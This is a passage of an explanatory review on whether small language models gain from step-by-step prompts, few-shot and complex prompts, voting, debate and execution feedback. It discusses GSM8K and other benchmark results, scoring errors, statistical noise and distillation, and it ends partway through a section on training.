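# Which Techniques Help Small Language Models: Step-by-Step Prompts, Complex Prompts, Debate and Execution Feedback

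## Small models, the techniques, and how a benefit is measured

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next and adding one. Small language models have far fewer parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, than large ones. Large models often answer better when a user asks them to reason in steps, gives them long and careful instructions, or has several copies of the model compare answers. Many people believe small models gain little from these techniques.

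In a literature review in *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) writes that small models often "lack the capacity to benefit" from methods that help bigger ones, namely complex prompting, chain of thought and multi-agent debate. McAndrews calls this a general finding but cites no work for it. The one study cited in the same paragraph is about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. In McAndrews's own experiments, small models did benefit from a loop that ran their code and gave them the error message.

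The claim that small models don't benefit from step-by-step prompts is ambiguous. It could mean that such a prompt does nothing for a 3B model (3 billion parameters), that it helps a 3B model less than it helps a 100B model, or that another method would have helped just as much with less compute. An experiment can settle one of these questions and leave the others open.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, is more hopeful. It argues that voting over several answers, feedback from a verifier (a program or model that checks answers) and access to tools can strengthen a small model's reasoning. None of these is on McAndrews's list of techniques that fail, so both papers could be right.

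### What makes a model small

A 7B model has seven billion parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Roughly half are in the feed-forward layers, which process each token, and about 38% are in the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, according to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* page. The number of parameters matters because they have to fit in memory. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) lists 15 GB of disk space and 30 GB of graphics memory for the 7B model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, against about 1 GB and 2 GB for the 0.5B model. Quantization reduces both by storing each parameter at lower precision. McAndrews fitted three quantized models of 1B, 1.5B and 3B into about 8 GB in total.

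There is no agreed upper limit for a "small" model. The NVIDIA paper defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough for one user, which in 2025 covered most models below 10B parameters. Srivastava and colleagues include models from a few hundred million parameters up to about 30B, plus larger ones compressed to need comparable resources. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, use the word for models from 0.6B to 32B, plus a few of up to 109B that activate only part of their parameters for each token. McAndrews covers only 1B to 3B. A limit of about 10B roughly matches what people run on their own machines. Apple's on-device model, for example, which is listed in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), has about 3B. But a result from a 32B model is weak evidence about a 1B model, even if both are called small.

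The main reason to use small models is that they cost less to run. The NVIDIA paper estimates that serving a 7B model instead of a 70B to 175B one cuts latency, energy use and computation by a factor of 10 to 30. A local model also works offline and keeps private data on the machine.

The model size needed for a given level of ability can fall over time. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) extrapolated from the fine-tuned models of the day and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of their school arithmetic problems. Srivastava and colleagues measured 84.7% for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, over three million times fewer.

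Whether a model is a base model or an instruct model matters as much as its size. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, which produces a base model that only continues the text it is given. Given an arithmetic question, it may well write a second question, since exercise sheets look like that. Further training on instructions and suitable replies produces an instruct model, which treats the same text as a request. This complicates the claim about small models, because some recent models write out their reasoning even when the prompt is a bare question. If a step-by-step prompt doesn't help such a model, the reason may be that the model already writes out the steps without it.

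### The techniques on one problem

In a sample problem from Cobbe and colleagues, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. How many cookies does each person get? She bakes 8 dozen, or 96, so each person gets 6.

With a direct question, the model receives that text and perhaps a line about the answer format. It returns "6", or "0.5" if it leaves out the factor of twelve.

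A step-by-step prompt asks the model to work through the problem before answering. The model writes out its chain of thought, for instance "4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96, 96 / 16 = 6", and then the answer. The steps can help because the model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has already written. Once it has written "96", only a division remains. The steps can also hurt, because an early mistake carries through to the answer. Cobbe and colleagues observed that solutions that go wrong soon become unrecoverable.

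A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the problem. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 up to five questions with their answers, then the new question, then the word "Answer:". Those examples showed only answers, but a few-shot prompt whose examples show worked solutions is also a step-by-step prompt. "Complex prompting" has no fixed definition, but it usually means combining several such parts. For the problem about Beth's cookies, a complex prompt might include a role ("you are a careful maths teacher"), a list of rules, several examples and a required output format, all of which the model has to process before it reaches the problem.

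Voting, also known as self-consistency, sends a model the same prompt several times and keeps the most common answer. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token, every answer would in principle be the same. The user therefore raises the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token. If five samples return 6, 6, 0.5, 6 and 96, the vote gives 6. The method works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If the model makes the same mistake in most samples, voting returns the wrong answer, even though a single sample might have been right.

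Debate adds an exchange of responses between several model instances, or "agents". Wynn, Satija and Hadfield describe the usual procedure in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025). The agents first answer independently, for example with 6, 6 and 0.5. Each then receives the problem again, along with its own previous response, the others' responses, and a prompt to use the others' reasoning as advice and give an updated answer. After a set number of rounds, a majority vote over the agents' last answers decides the result. In this example, the third agent may notice that it left out the dozen. But if two agents had made that error, the one that was right might switch to their wrong answer.

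Execution feedback gives the model information from outside itself, namely the result of running its code. The prompt asks for a short Python program that computes the answer, and a harness (the program around the model that builds its prompts and runs its output) executes it. Suppose the code defines `batches` and then uses `batch`. Python stops with a NameError that gives the line and the unknown name. The model then receives the problem, the failed code and the error message, and returns a new version. A repair loop repeats this until the code passes its tests (early stopping) or the attempts run out. If the code instead leaves out a multiplication by twelve, it runs without an error and prints 0.5. Only a test that includes the correct answer, 6, can catch this mistake, and even then the message shows that the result is wrong but not why.

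The techniques differ a good deal in how often they call the model:

| Technique | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 1 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 1, with a longer output |
| Few-shot or complex prompt | 1, with a longer input |
| Voting | 1 per sample |
| Debate | agents × rounds, so 9 for three agents and three rounds |
| Execution feedback | 1, plus 1 per repair, so at most 4 with three repairs |

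### The recurring benchmarks

Five sets of problems supply most of the evidence.

- GSM8K, the source of Beth's cookies, has 8,500 grade-school word problems of two to eight steps each, about 1,000 of them for testing.
- MMLU, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 14,079 four-choice test questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Guessing gives 25%, which is about what GPT-3 scored in 2020 in its versions up to 13B.
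- CommonsenseQA, which Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, built from a graph of everyday concepts, has 12,247 five-choice questions, such as where on a river one can hold up a cup to catch water on a sunny day (a waterfall). People get 89% right.
- HumanEval consists of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes it.
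- MBPP has 974 short Python tasks with three tests each, according to *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023). McAndrews used a cleaned-up subset of 427.

The usual score for the two programming sets is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves when it generates one program per problem. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k generated programs passes.

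The answer keys contain some errors. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems have breaking errors, yet one of the three sample solutions they print is wrong. In that problem, Tina buys 36 sodas, three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. The printed solution adds an extra 3 to the number drunk, so it gives 11 sodas left over instead of 14.

### What counts as a benefit

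Whether a technique "helps" depends first on what it is compared with. Wynn and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K problems. One instance scored 76.4%. Three instances scored 87.6% when they voted on their first answers, and 84.2% after two further rounds of debate. Debate therefore scored 7.8 percentage points higher than a single answer but 3.4 points lower than the vote, which used a third as many model calls.

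A matched budget removes that ambiguity by letting both methods generate the same amount of text. Ferreira and colleagues compare three agents debating for three rounds with a vote over nine independent samples. Even this comparison favors debate. Both methods generate roughly the same number of tokens, but debaters must also read one another's answers each round, so debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total.

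Repair loops should also be compared with a baseline that gets the same number of attempts, but they seldom are. McAndrews's loop writes up to four programs, checking each against the benchmark's own tests and stopping at the first success, while its baseline writes only one. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra attempts rather than the error messages. A stricter control would generate up to four independent programs and accept any that passes.

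A program then has to find the answer in the model's output, and small models are bad at keeping to a format. Srivastava and colleagues had people mark 100 GSM8K responses from SmolLM2-1.7B, an instruct model with 1.7B parameters. They marked 43 correct, while a widely used evaluation program marked 18 correct and a pattern-matching script 37. On CommonsenseQA, the script found 9 correct answers where people found 62. A prompt that only tidies the output could raise such a score substantially without improving the reasoning. Finding the answer can also be hard in debate because agents quote each other's answers before settling on one, so Ferreira and colleagues count the last answer in a response.

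Percentage points are a safer unit for reporting gains than ratios, because a low baseline can make a small gain look large as a ratio. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6B model to write out its steps, and it solved 20.6% of GSM8K. When they trained it to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2%. This small model therefore gained from a chain of thought, though through training rather than a prompt. The gain can be correctly described as 15.4 percentage points or as a roughly fourfold improvement.

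That leaves chance. A model that is right half of the time will not score exactly 50 on every set of 100 questions, just as 100 coin tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score p on n right-or-wrong questions as

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 40% to 60%. At 90% accuracy the standard error is 3 points, and on 1,000 questions at 50% it is 1.6. The difference between two scores includes the uncertainty of both. Wang (2025) calculates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, at 50% accuracy on HumanEval, two models need a gap of about 11 points before an ordinary test counts it as significant.

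A paired comparison, which tests both methods on the same questions, measures a gain more precisely. Only the questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Suppose a technique fixes 12 of 100 answers and breaks 4, raising the score from 50 to 58. If we treat the two scores as separate, the 8-point gain has an interval of about ±14 points, so the true gain could easily be zero. With pairing, the interval shrinks to just under ±8 points, and the gain is barely distinguishable from zero. Many of the effects that people report for small models are smaller than 8 points.

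Running the model several times on the same questions reduces the noise from variation in its answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. Greedy decoding removes the variation in answers but can increase the variance between questions. In Miller's example of a true/false test, lowering the temperature to zero triples that variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, because a question that the model got right 60% of the time now counts as always right. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. Still, single runs can mislead badly. McAndrews repeated four HumanEval configurations five times each, and every average was lower than the original single run, by 5 to 8 problems out of 164. McAndrews reports this as a relative inflation of 5 to 7%, which is 3 to 5 percentage points.

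By this standard, Wynn and colleagues' evidence is stronger for the gain from voting than for the loss from debate. Their standard errors over five repetitions are about 2 points, so the 11-point gain from voting is much larger than the noise, but the 3.4 points that debate then lost could be noise, judging by that row of results alone. Published standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines understate them by 40 to 60%.

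## The 2022 experiment in which step-by-step prompts hurt small models

The claim that chain of thought doesn't help small models comes from the paper that made step-by-step prompts popular. *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, January 2022) showed that large models solve far more word problems when the examples in their prompt include worked steps, but the smallest models solve fewer.

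### The prompts and the models

The researchers wrote eight arithmetic questions with solutions and put all eight before each test problem. In one question, a room has 9 computers and someone adds 5 more on each of 4 days. The step-by-step prompt gives the working (5 × 4 = 20 computers added, 9 + 20 = 29) and then the answer. The comparison prompt has the same eight questions and answers without the working, so any difference in accuracy comes from the steps.

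The experiment also tested why the steps help, using Google's 137B LaMDA model. LaMDA solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems without steps and 14.3% with them. When the examples had a row of dots in place of the steps, it solved 6.4%, so the extra tokens alone did not help. When the steps came after the answer, it solved 6.1%. The gain therefore depends on the model writing useful steps before it answers, so a model that writes poor steps is less likely to benefit.

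Answer-only examples turned out to be a good baseline because they discourage models from reasoning unprompted, a benefit that hardly mattered in 2022. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open models of up to 35B parameters for the final answer alone. On GSM8K, 43.7% of answers still ran past 16 tokens, and most of these contained reasoning. When the prompt included five answer-only examples, the share of long answers fell to 4.0%.

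The first version of Wei and colleagues' paper mainly tested LaMDA, in five sizes from 420M to 137B. The final version added Google's PaLM and UL2 and more of OpenAI's models. The table lists the models' GSM8K accuracies in order of model size. It leaves out OpenAI's Codex, whose accuracy rose from 19.7% to 63.1% with step-by-step prompts, because the paper doesn't give its size.

| Model | Parameters | Answers only (%) | With steps (%) | Change (points) |
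|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350M | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 420M | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3B | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| LaMDA | 2B | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| PaLM | 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| UL2 | 20B | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| PaLM | 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| LaMDA | 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
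| GPT-3 | 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

### Two thresholds, 100B and 10B

Wei and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompts raise accuracy only in models of about 100B parameters and lower it in most models under 10B. They would therefore expect the prompts to neither help nor hurt a 30B model.

The 100B figure doesn't fit the paper's own final results. With step-by-step prompts, the 62B PaLM gained 20.3 points on GSM8K and rose from 7.3% to 73.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps. The figure dates from the paper's first version, in which the only model between 8B and 137B was the 68B LaMDA, which gained just 2.5 points on GSM8K. It stayed in the paper after PaLM was added. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) still quotes it and extends it to few-shot abilities in general.

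The 10B figure fits better, since all seven models below 10B lost accuracy on GSM8K. But the losses are only 0.8 to 2.2 points, and they could hardly have been bigger, because none of these models solved even 5% of the problems without step-by-step prompts. PaLM 8B's loss is about 11 of the 1,319 test problems, which could easily be chance. The other six losses are probably real, but we can learn little from them about how much the prompts hurt a model that can solve the problems.

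Scores on other benchmarks had more room to rise or fall. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step prompt lowered the 420M LaMDA's score from 46.4% to 24.9%. But PaLM 8B improved on four of the five main arithmetic benchmarks, and its score at judging whether sentences about sports were plausible rose from 55.1% to 75.2%.

### Why the small models failed

The paper gives three explanations. One is that small models often repeat themselves or never finish their reasoning, so a program can't extract an answer. The results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, support this. The 350M GPT-3 model scored 20.6% without steps and 0.9% with them, while random guessing would score about 50%. A model can only score 0.9% on such questions if it almost never gives a usable answer.

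Some of the harm may also come from formatting. The first version of the paper counted every response without the words "The answer is" as wrong, and even the 137B LaMDA wrote those words only 80% of the time. A model shown eight answers without reasoning has much less opportunity to go off track before giving its own.

Another explanation is weak arithmetic. To test this, the researchers had a Python program recalculate the equations that the models wrote. On MAWPS, a collection of mostly simple word problems, UL2 20B scored 16.6% without steps, 19.1% with steps, and 42.7% with steps and recalculation. The model had evidently set up many problems correctly and then miscalculated. On the harder GSM8K, recalculation raised its score only from 4.4% to 6.9%, so the reasoning must usually have been wrong.

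The remaining explanation is that small models fail at symbol mapping, or applying a demonstrated procedure to new symbols. In one test, models had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Elon Musk" gives "nk". The examples in the prompt show the whole procedure, and the model only has to repeat it with another name. LaMDA got under 12% of names right at 8B parameters, about half at 68B and 77.5% at 137B. The step-by-step prompt still helped the 8B model, which got only 1.5% right without it.

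To find out what improves with model size, the researchers read 45 wrong solutions by PaLM 62B and sorted them by cause. In 20 of them the model had misunderstood the problem, and in 18 it had left out a step. The other 7 included invented facts, repetition and mixed-up numbers. The larger PaLM 540B solved 22 of the 45 problems. It fixed 12 of the 18 missing steps but only 6 of the 20 misunderstandings.

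In one of these problems, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces, and the model must find how many pieces she gets. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. PaLM 540B converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8. The 62B model skipped the conversion and multiplied instead of dividing. Neither a calculator nor a stricter answer format would have helped, because its multiplication was correct and its answer was easy to extract.

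The error analysis helps explain why PaLM 540B does better than PaLM 62B. It is weaker evidence about why small models fail, because PaLM 62B also gained a lot from the prompts.

### Whether size was the cause

Small size alone doesn't explain the failures, because models of the same size responded differently. On MAWPS, step-by-step prompts raised the 8B PaLM's score from 26.2% to 30.5% but lowered the 8B LaMDA's from 5.3% to 4.8%. On GSM8K, the 62B PaLM also gained more than the 137B LaMDA. Some other difference between the two families, such as the training data, must matter a good deal.

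Model size was also confounded with training compute, as Wei and colleagues note. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. If the PaLM models all processed about the same amount of text, training the 540B model took nearly 70 times as much compute as training the 8B one. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a small model would still fail after much longer training.

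Most of the models were also base models. The exceptions were the GPT-3 models, which the authors presumed were versions OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Step-by-step prompts still lowered the 6.7B GPT-3 model's GSM8K score by 1.6 points, so the instruction training of the time wasn't enough to make the steps useful.

Developers now train small models on far more text, including many worked solutions. The 3B Qwen2.5 model that Srivastava and colleagues tested scored far higher on GSM8K than PaLM 540B. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), step-by-step prompts raised the scores of 7B, 8B and 32B instruct models by 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, reports that the model size required for chain of thought is still shrinking.

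The more modest claim that larger models gain more than smaller ones from step-by-step prompts has mixed support. Ariel and colleagues tested it in eight series of models, each from one developer, and measured the gain against two baselines. In the first, they asked the model for the answer alone. In the second, they began the answer for the model and cut it off after 16 tokens. On logic and language tasks, the claim held in six series against the first baseline and in all eight against the second. On competition mathematics, it held in seven against the first and four against the second.

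### A lower threshold, at 1.6B

*Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, February 2025) proposed a much lower threshold of about 1.6 billion parameters. Hsiao and Dutta tested 23 models with up to 9 billion parameters from the GPT-2, SmolLM2, OpenELM, TinyLlama, Stable LM 2 and Gemma 2 families. Each model was given 1,221 questions from CommonsenseQA, each preceded by seven of the worked examples from the 2022 paper. Accuracy ranged from 4.2% for the smallest GPT-2 to 75.9% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

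The evidence for the threshold comes largely from two models next to each other in this ranking. The largest GPT-2, with 1.54B parameters, scored 19.6%, about what guessing among five options would give. Stable LM 2, with 1.64B, scored 43.0%. The extra 0.1B parameters are unlikely to explain the difference. GPT-2, from 2019, was trained on 40 GB of web text, while Stable LM 2, from 2024, was trained on a far larger mixture that included code and mathematics. Hsiao and Dutta acknowledge that the OpenELM models, which go up to 3B, don't follow the pattern at all.

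Hsiao and Dutta also had the models write proofs for logic problems with made-up words. For example, sterpuses are transparent and Wren is a sterpus, so Wren is transparent. There were 100 problems for each of six rules of deduction. On proof by contradiction, the 1.54B GPT-2 solved none and an instruct version of Stable LM 2 solved 22. On proof by cases, Hsiao and Dutta put the jump in scores at a smaller model size, between a GPT-2 of about 0.8B that solved none and an OpenELM instruct model of 1.1B that solved 53. Every model scored above 95% on conjunctions ("Alex is earthy" and "Alex is an impus", so "Alex is an earthy impus"), so there was no such jump.

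Their figures for smaller models make these breaks less clear. OpenELM 270M, a quarter the size of the 1.1B model, solved 41 of the proofs by cases. The jump therefore seems to reflect the difference between GPT-2 and newer models more than the difference between small and larger ones. GPT-2 was also at a disadvantage in the logic tests, because it can process only 1,024 tokens at once and so received three examples while the other models received eight.

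The repetition penalty may have affected every score. Hsiao and Dutta set it to 0.0001 to keep the models from returning empty text. In the software they used, 1 is neutral and lower values make a model more likely to repeat tokens. A value this low strongly pushes models to copy from the prompt and may well have affected some models more than others.

Training could also move a model past the supposed threshold. Hsiao and Dutta fine-tuned six of the smallest models on worked proofs of the same kinds, and OpenELM 270M went from 3% to 46% on proof by contradiction, about twice the score of the 1.6B model. But SmolLM2 135M fell from 3% to 0% on the same rule.

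Hsiao and Dutta report no scores for the same models without step-by-step prompts, so their results don't show which models benefit from them. Their 1.6B figure estimates the size at which models begin to answer correctly when given such a prompt. Without it, some of the smaller models might have done even worse, and some of the larger ones just as well.

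## Five prompts tried on 72 small models, and training that builds in the steps

Srivastava and colleagues tested the same models with and without step-by-step prompts. Their study covers 72 models and compares five prompts on GSM8K. They concluded that a plain question works about as well as more elaborate prompts.

### Five ways to ask the same question

The direct prompt contains only the question. The step-by-step prompt adds "Let's think step by step." Two other prompts put solved problems before the question, five in one and eight in the other, and the last combines five solved problems with the step-by-step sentence. The researchers ran each prompt three times and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo mark the answers.

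The count of 72 includes each compressed version of a model as a separate model. Without those versions, 20 models have scores for all five prompts, and 16 of them have 8B parameters or fewer. The table gives the average accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, for 13 of those 16.

| Model | Parameters | Direct | Step-by-step | 5 examples | 5 examples, step-by-step | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
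| Qwen2 | 0.5B | 37.3 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 28.5 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 46.8 | 46.9 | 42.7 | 43.2 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | 36.4 | 39.0 | 33.7 | 32.7 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 70.0 | 70.2 | 69.7 | 68.5 | 69.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7B | 46.2 | 43.8 | 44.2 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3B | 73.5 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 72.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 84.7 | 84.4 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 85.5 | 87.1 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 82.9 |
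| Minitron | 4B | 28.0 | 28.7 | 35.4 | 34.8 | 34.1 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 57.9 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.1 | 91.9 | 91.3 |
| Phi-3-small | 7B | 70.1 | 81.7 | 83.1 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B | 83.5 | 85.3 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 83.5 |

The step-by-step prompt scored higher than the direct prompt for 13 of the 16 models, with a median gain of 0.9 points, although Srivastava and colleagues write that direct prompts consistently match or beat the others. A fair coin lands heads 13 or more times in 16 tosses only about 1% of the time. Models from one family tend to behave alike, so the probability of getting this result by luck is higher than that, but there is probably a small gain.

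Solved examples did more harm, mainly to the smallest models. Adding five lowered the 0.5B Qwen2 model's score by 11 points, but examples usually made little difference to models of 3B and larger. The examples included GSM8K's worked solutions, so all three few-shot prompts showed the models reasoning steps, even those without the step-by-step sentence.

Two models in the table don't fit the overall conclusion. Phi-3-small gained 11.6 points from the step-by-step sentence and 15.9 from the sentence and five examples together. Minitron, a base model, gained about 7 points from examples but less than 1 from the sentence.

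Pruned models are another exception. Pruning shrinks a model by setting its less important parameters to zero. In a pruned 8B Llama-3.1, the step-by-step sentence raised accuracy from 51.9% to 60.3%, while five examples lowered it to 9.7%. The few-shot prompts ended with "Can you solve this question?", and one pruned model replied only that it could. To another problem, it replied "Let me know in the comments below!" Neither reply contains an attempt at a solution, so the few-shot scores of pruned models don't show how well they do arithmetic.

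The researchers also conclude that too many instructions can confuse small models. They wrote a prompt that would test this well by telling the model to break the problem into parts, solve each part with detailed reasoning, combine the results and double-check them, but their table of GSM8K results has no column for it. They report only observing informally that adding more instructions sometimes led a model to solve a problem it had previously failed, and sometimes caused new mistakes. They also found that models usually followed instructions better when these came after the question.

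The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of prompt. With the direct prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.8% and the same-sized Mistral-7B scored 54.8%. Even the 1.5B Qwen2.5 beat the 7B Mistral by 15 points. Size predicts accuracy poorly across families but well within the Qwen2.5 family, with scores rising from 46.8% at 0.5B to 95.4% at 32B. Srivastava and colleagues credit Qwen2.5's results to its 18 trillion tokens of training text, against 7 trillion for Qwen2, and to the further training that followed.

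### Asking for steps and having steps

Srivastava and colleagues say in an appendix that the step-by-step sentence adds so little mainly because recent models write out steps anyway. One of their examples is a problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white. Given only the question, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it would "break it down step by step", worked out the blue fiber, the white fiber and the total, and answered 3. Its response was nearly the same when the prompt included the step-by-step sentence.

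So the direct prompt doesn't show how a model performs without steps. The experiment supports the claim that *asking* for steps adds little, but testing whether the steps themselves help would require a prompt that suppresses them.

The paper includes a small test of this kind. On 100 GSM8K problems, a human marker found 81 correct responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 43 from SmolLM2-1.7B. A row labeled "Direct Answer" in the same table gives only 18 and 5. These can't be scores for the plain question, because the models did far better with it on the full test set. They almost certainly come from a prompt that asks for the final number "without any explanation", since the same two numbers appear in a separate test of how well the models follow instructions.

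The instruction test also records how often the models obeyed:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction | 46 | 77 |
| of these, correct | 1 | 2 |
| Did not follow it | 54 | 23 |
| of these, correct | 17 | 3 |

When the models followed the prompt, they solved only 2 to 3% of the problems. Nearly all of Llama's correct answers came from responses that didn't follow it. The models may have broken the prompt's rule more often on easier problems, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But the overall drops, from 81 to 18 and from 43 to 5, are far too large to be due to chance. These small models depend heavily on writing out steps to solve arithmetic word problems.

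The models depend less on the steps when a question mainly tests knowledge. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored the same in the "Direct Answer" row as in the human marking, 93% on the easier set and 82% on the harder one. SmolLM2 lost 17 points on the easier set and 7 on the harder one, compared with 38 on GSM8K.

Models can also make mistakes when they work in steps without being told to. When asked to sort 32 positive and negative numbers, Llama-3.1-8B treated removing the minus signs as a necessary first step. It sorted the resulting numbers and then returned the original list unchanged.

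### Scores that depend on the marking

lm-evaluation-harness, the evaluation program that missed many of SmolLM2-1.7B's correct answers, missed even more of Llama-3.1-8B's. It gave the model 22% on the 100 problems where the human marker gave it 81%. But in the researchers' own run on the full test set with five examples, the program reported 75% or 77%, depending on how strictly it matched the answer. The 22% score therefore probably reflects a mismatch between the program and the format of those particular responses.

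Qwen2.5-3B is a cleaner example. The program scored it at 11.0% with strict matching and 63.7% with looser matching, while GPT-4 Turbo marked about 85% of its answers correct under similar prompts. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the program reported 29.9% for the base model and 0.3% for the instruct model, but GPT-4 Turbo gave the instruct model 41 to 46%. Someone who saw only the program's scores would wrongly conclude that instruction training had destroyed the model's arithmetic.

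The same problem affects comparisons between papers. In *EasyMath*, Karki, Kamphuis and Frey (2025) report that six models, from 70M to 3B parameters, all scored exactly 0% on GSM8K without examples. They take this as a sign that GSM8K is too hard for small models. But two of the six, the math-specialized 1.5B AceMath and the 3B Llama-3.2, solved about a third of the much harder competition problems in MATH. Srivastava and colleagues found the opposite pattern for the 3B Llama, with 73.5% on GSM8K and 0.14% on MATH. One model is unlikely to be that good and that bad at both benchmarks, so most likely each paper's scoring program failed to recognize correct answers on one of them.

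Using a large model as a judge avoids most of these errors. GPT-4 Turbo's marks matched the human marker's on at least 98 of 100 GSM8K responses from each of two models. GPT-4 sometimes accepted long, nonsensical responses that contained some correct reasoning. To limit this, the researchers shortened long responses before sending them to the judge.

### Writing a solution and judging one

A model that writes good steps can still be poor at checking them. Srivastava and colleagues also used MR-GSM8K, in which a model reads a finished solution and decides whether it is correct. If it is wrong, the model must find the first wrong step and explain the error.

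Qwen2.5-3B, which solves 85% of GSM8K problems itself, rejected 87% of the incorrect solutions but also 60% of the correct ones. It found the first wrong step in only 10% of the incorrect solutions and explained the error in 4%. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite bias, accepting 95% of the correct solutions but rejecting only 17% of the incorrect ones. Qwen2.5-32B judged about 85% of each kind correctly. The two smaller models' poor judgment of solutions matters for any technique in which small models judge answers, including their own.

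The models' skill at writing solutions is also somewhat fragile. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 68% overall, 16 points less than on the originals. The 32B model lost 13 points. The 3B model scored 78% when only the numbers changed, so it can't simply have memorized the answers. It scored 16% when the problem left out a necessary fact and it should have noticed.

### How training adds the steps

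Developers mainly use two methods to train a model to reason in steps. In distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, writes solutions to many problems. The developers usually discard solutions with wrong answers and fine-tune the smaller model, the student, on the rest. For a problem x and a teacher's solution with tokens y₁ to yₘ, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

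The sum runs over all tokens in the solution and is small when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. The student therefore learns to continue solutions as the teacher would, including the teacher's phrasing and checking.

Reinforcement learning uses the model's own solutions instead. The model might write eight solutions to one problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the tokens in successful solutions more likely and those in failed solutions less likely. This needs no teacher, but the model has to succeed occasionally. If all eight solutions are wrong, the comparison gives no basis for favoring any of them. This is a problem for weak models and one reason to distill first.

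The Chinese company DeepSeek used its 671B reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to teach a series of student models from 1.5B to 70B. Another team trained the 1.5B student further with reinforcement learning to make DeepScaleR-1.5B. According to the title of its announcement, DeepScaleR-1.5B surpasses o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. If a model this small can do that even on selected benchmarks, it can clearly use reasoning steps. How well a small model learns to use them depends on its training data.

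### Solutions that are too long for the student

Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, or on more thorough solutions, doesn't always produce a better model. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten instruct models with 0.5B to 70B parameters on solutions to problems from MATH's 7,500-problem training set and made two comparisons.

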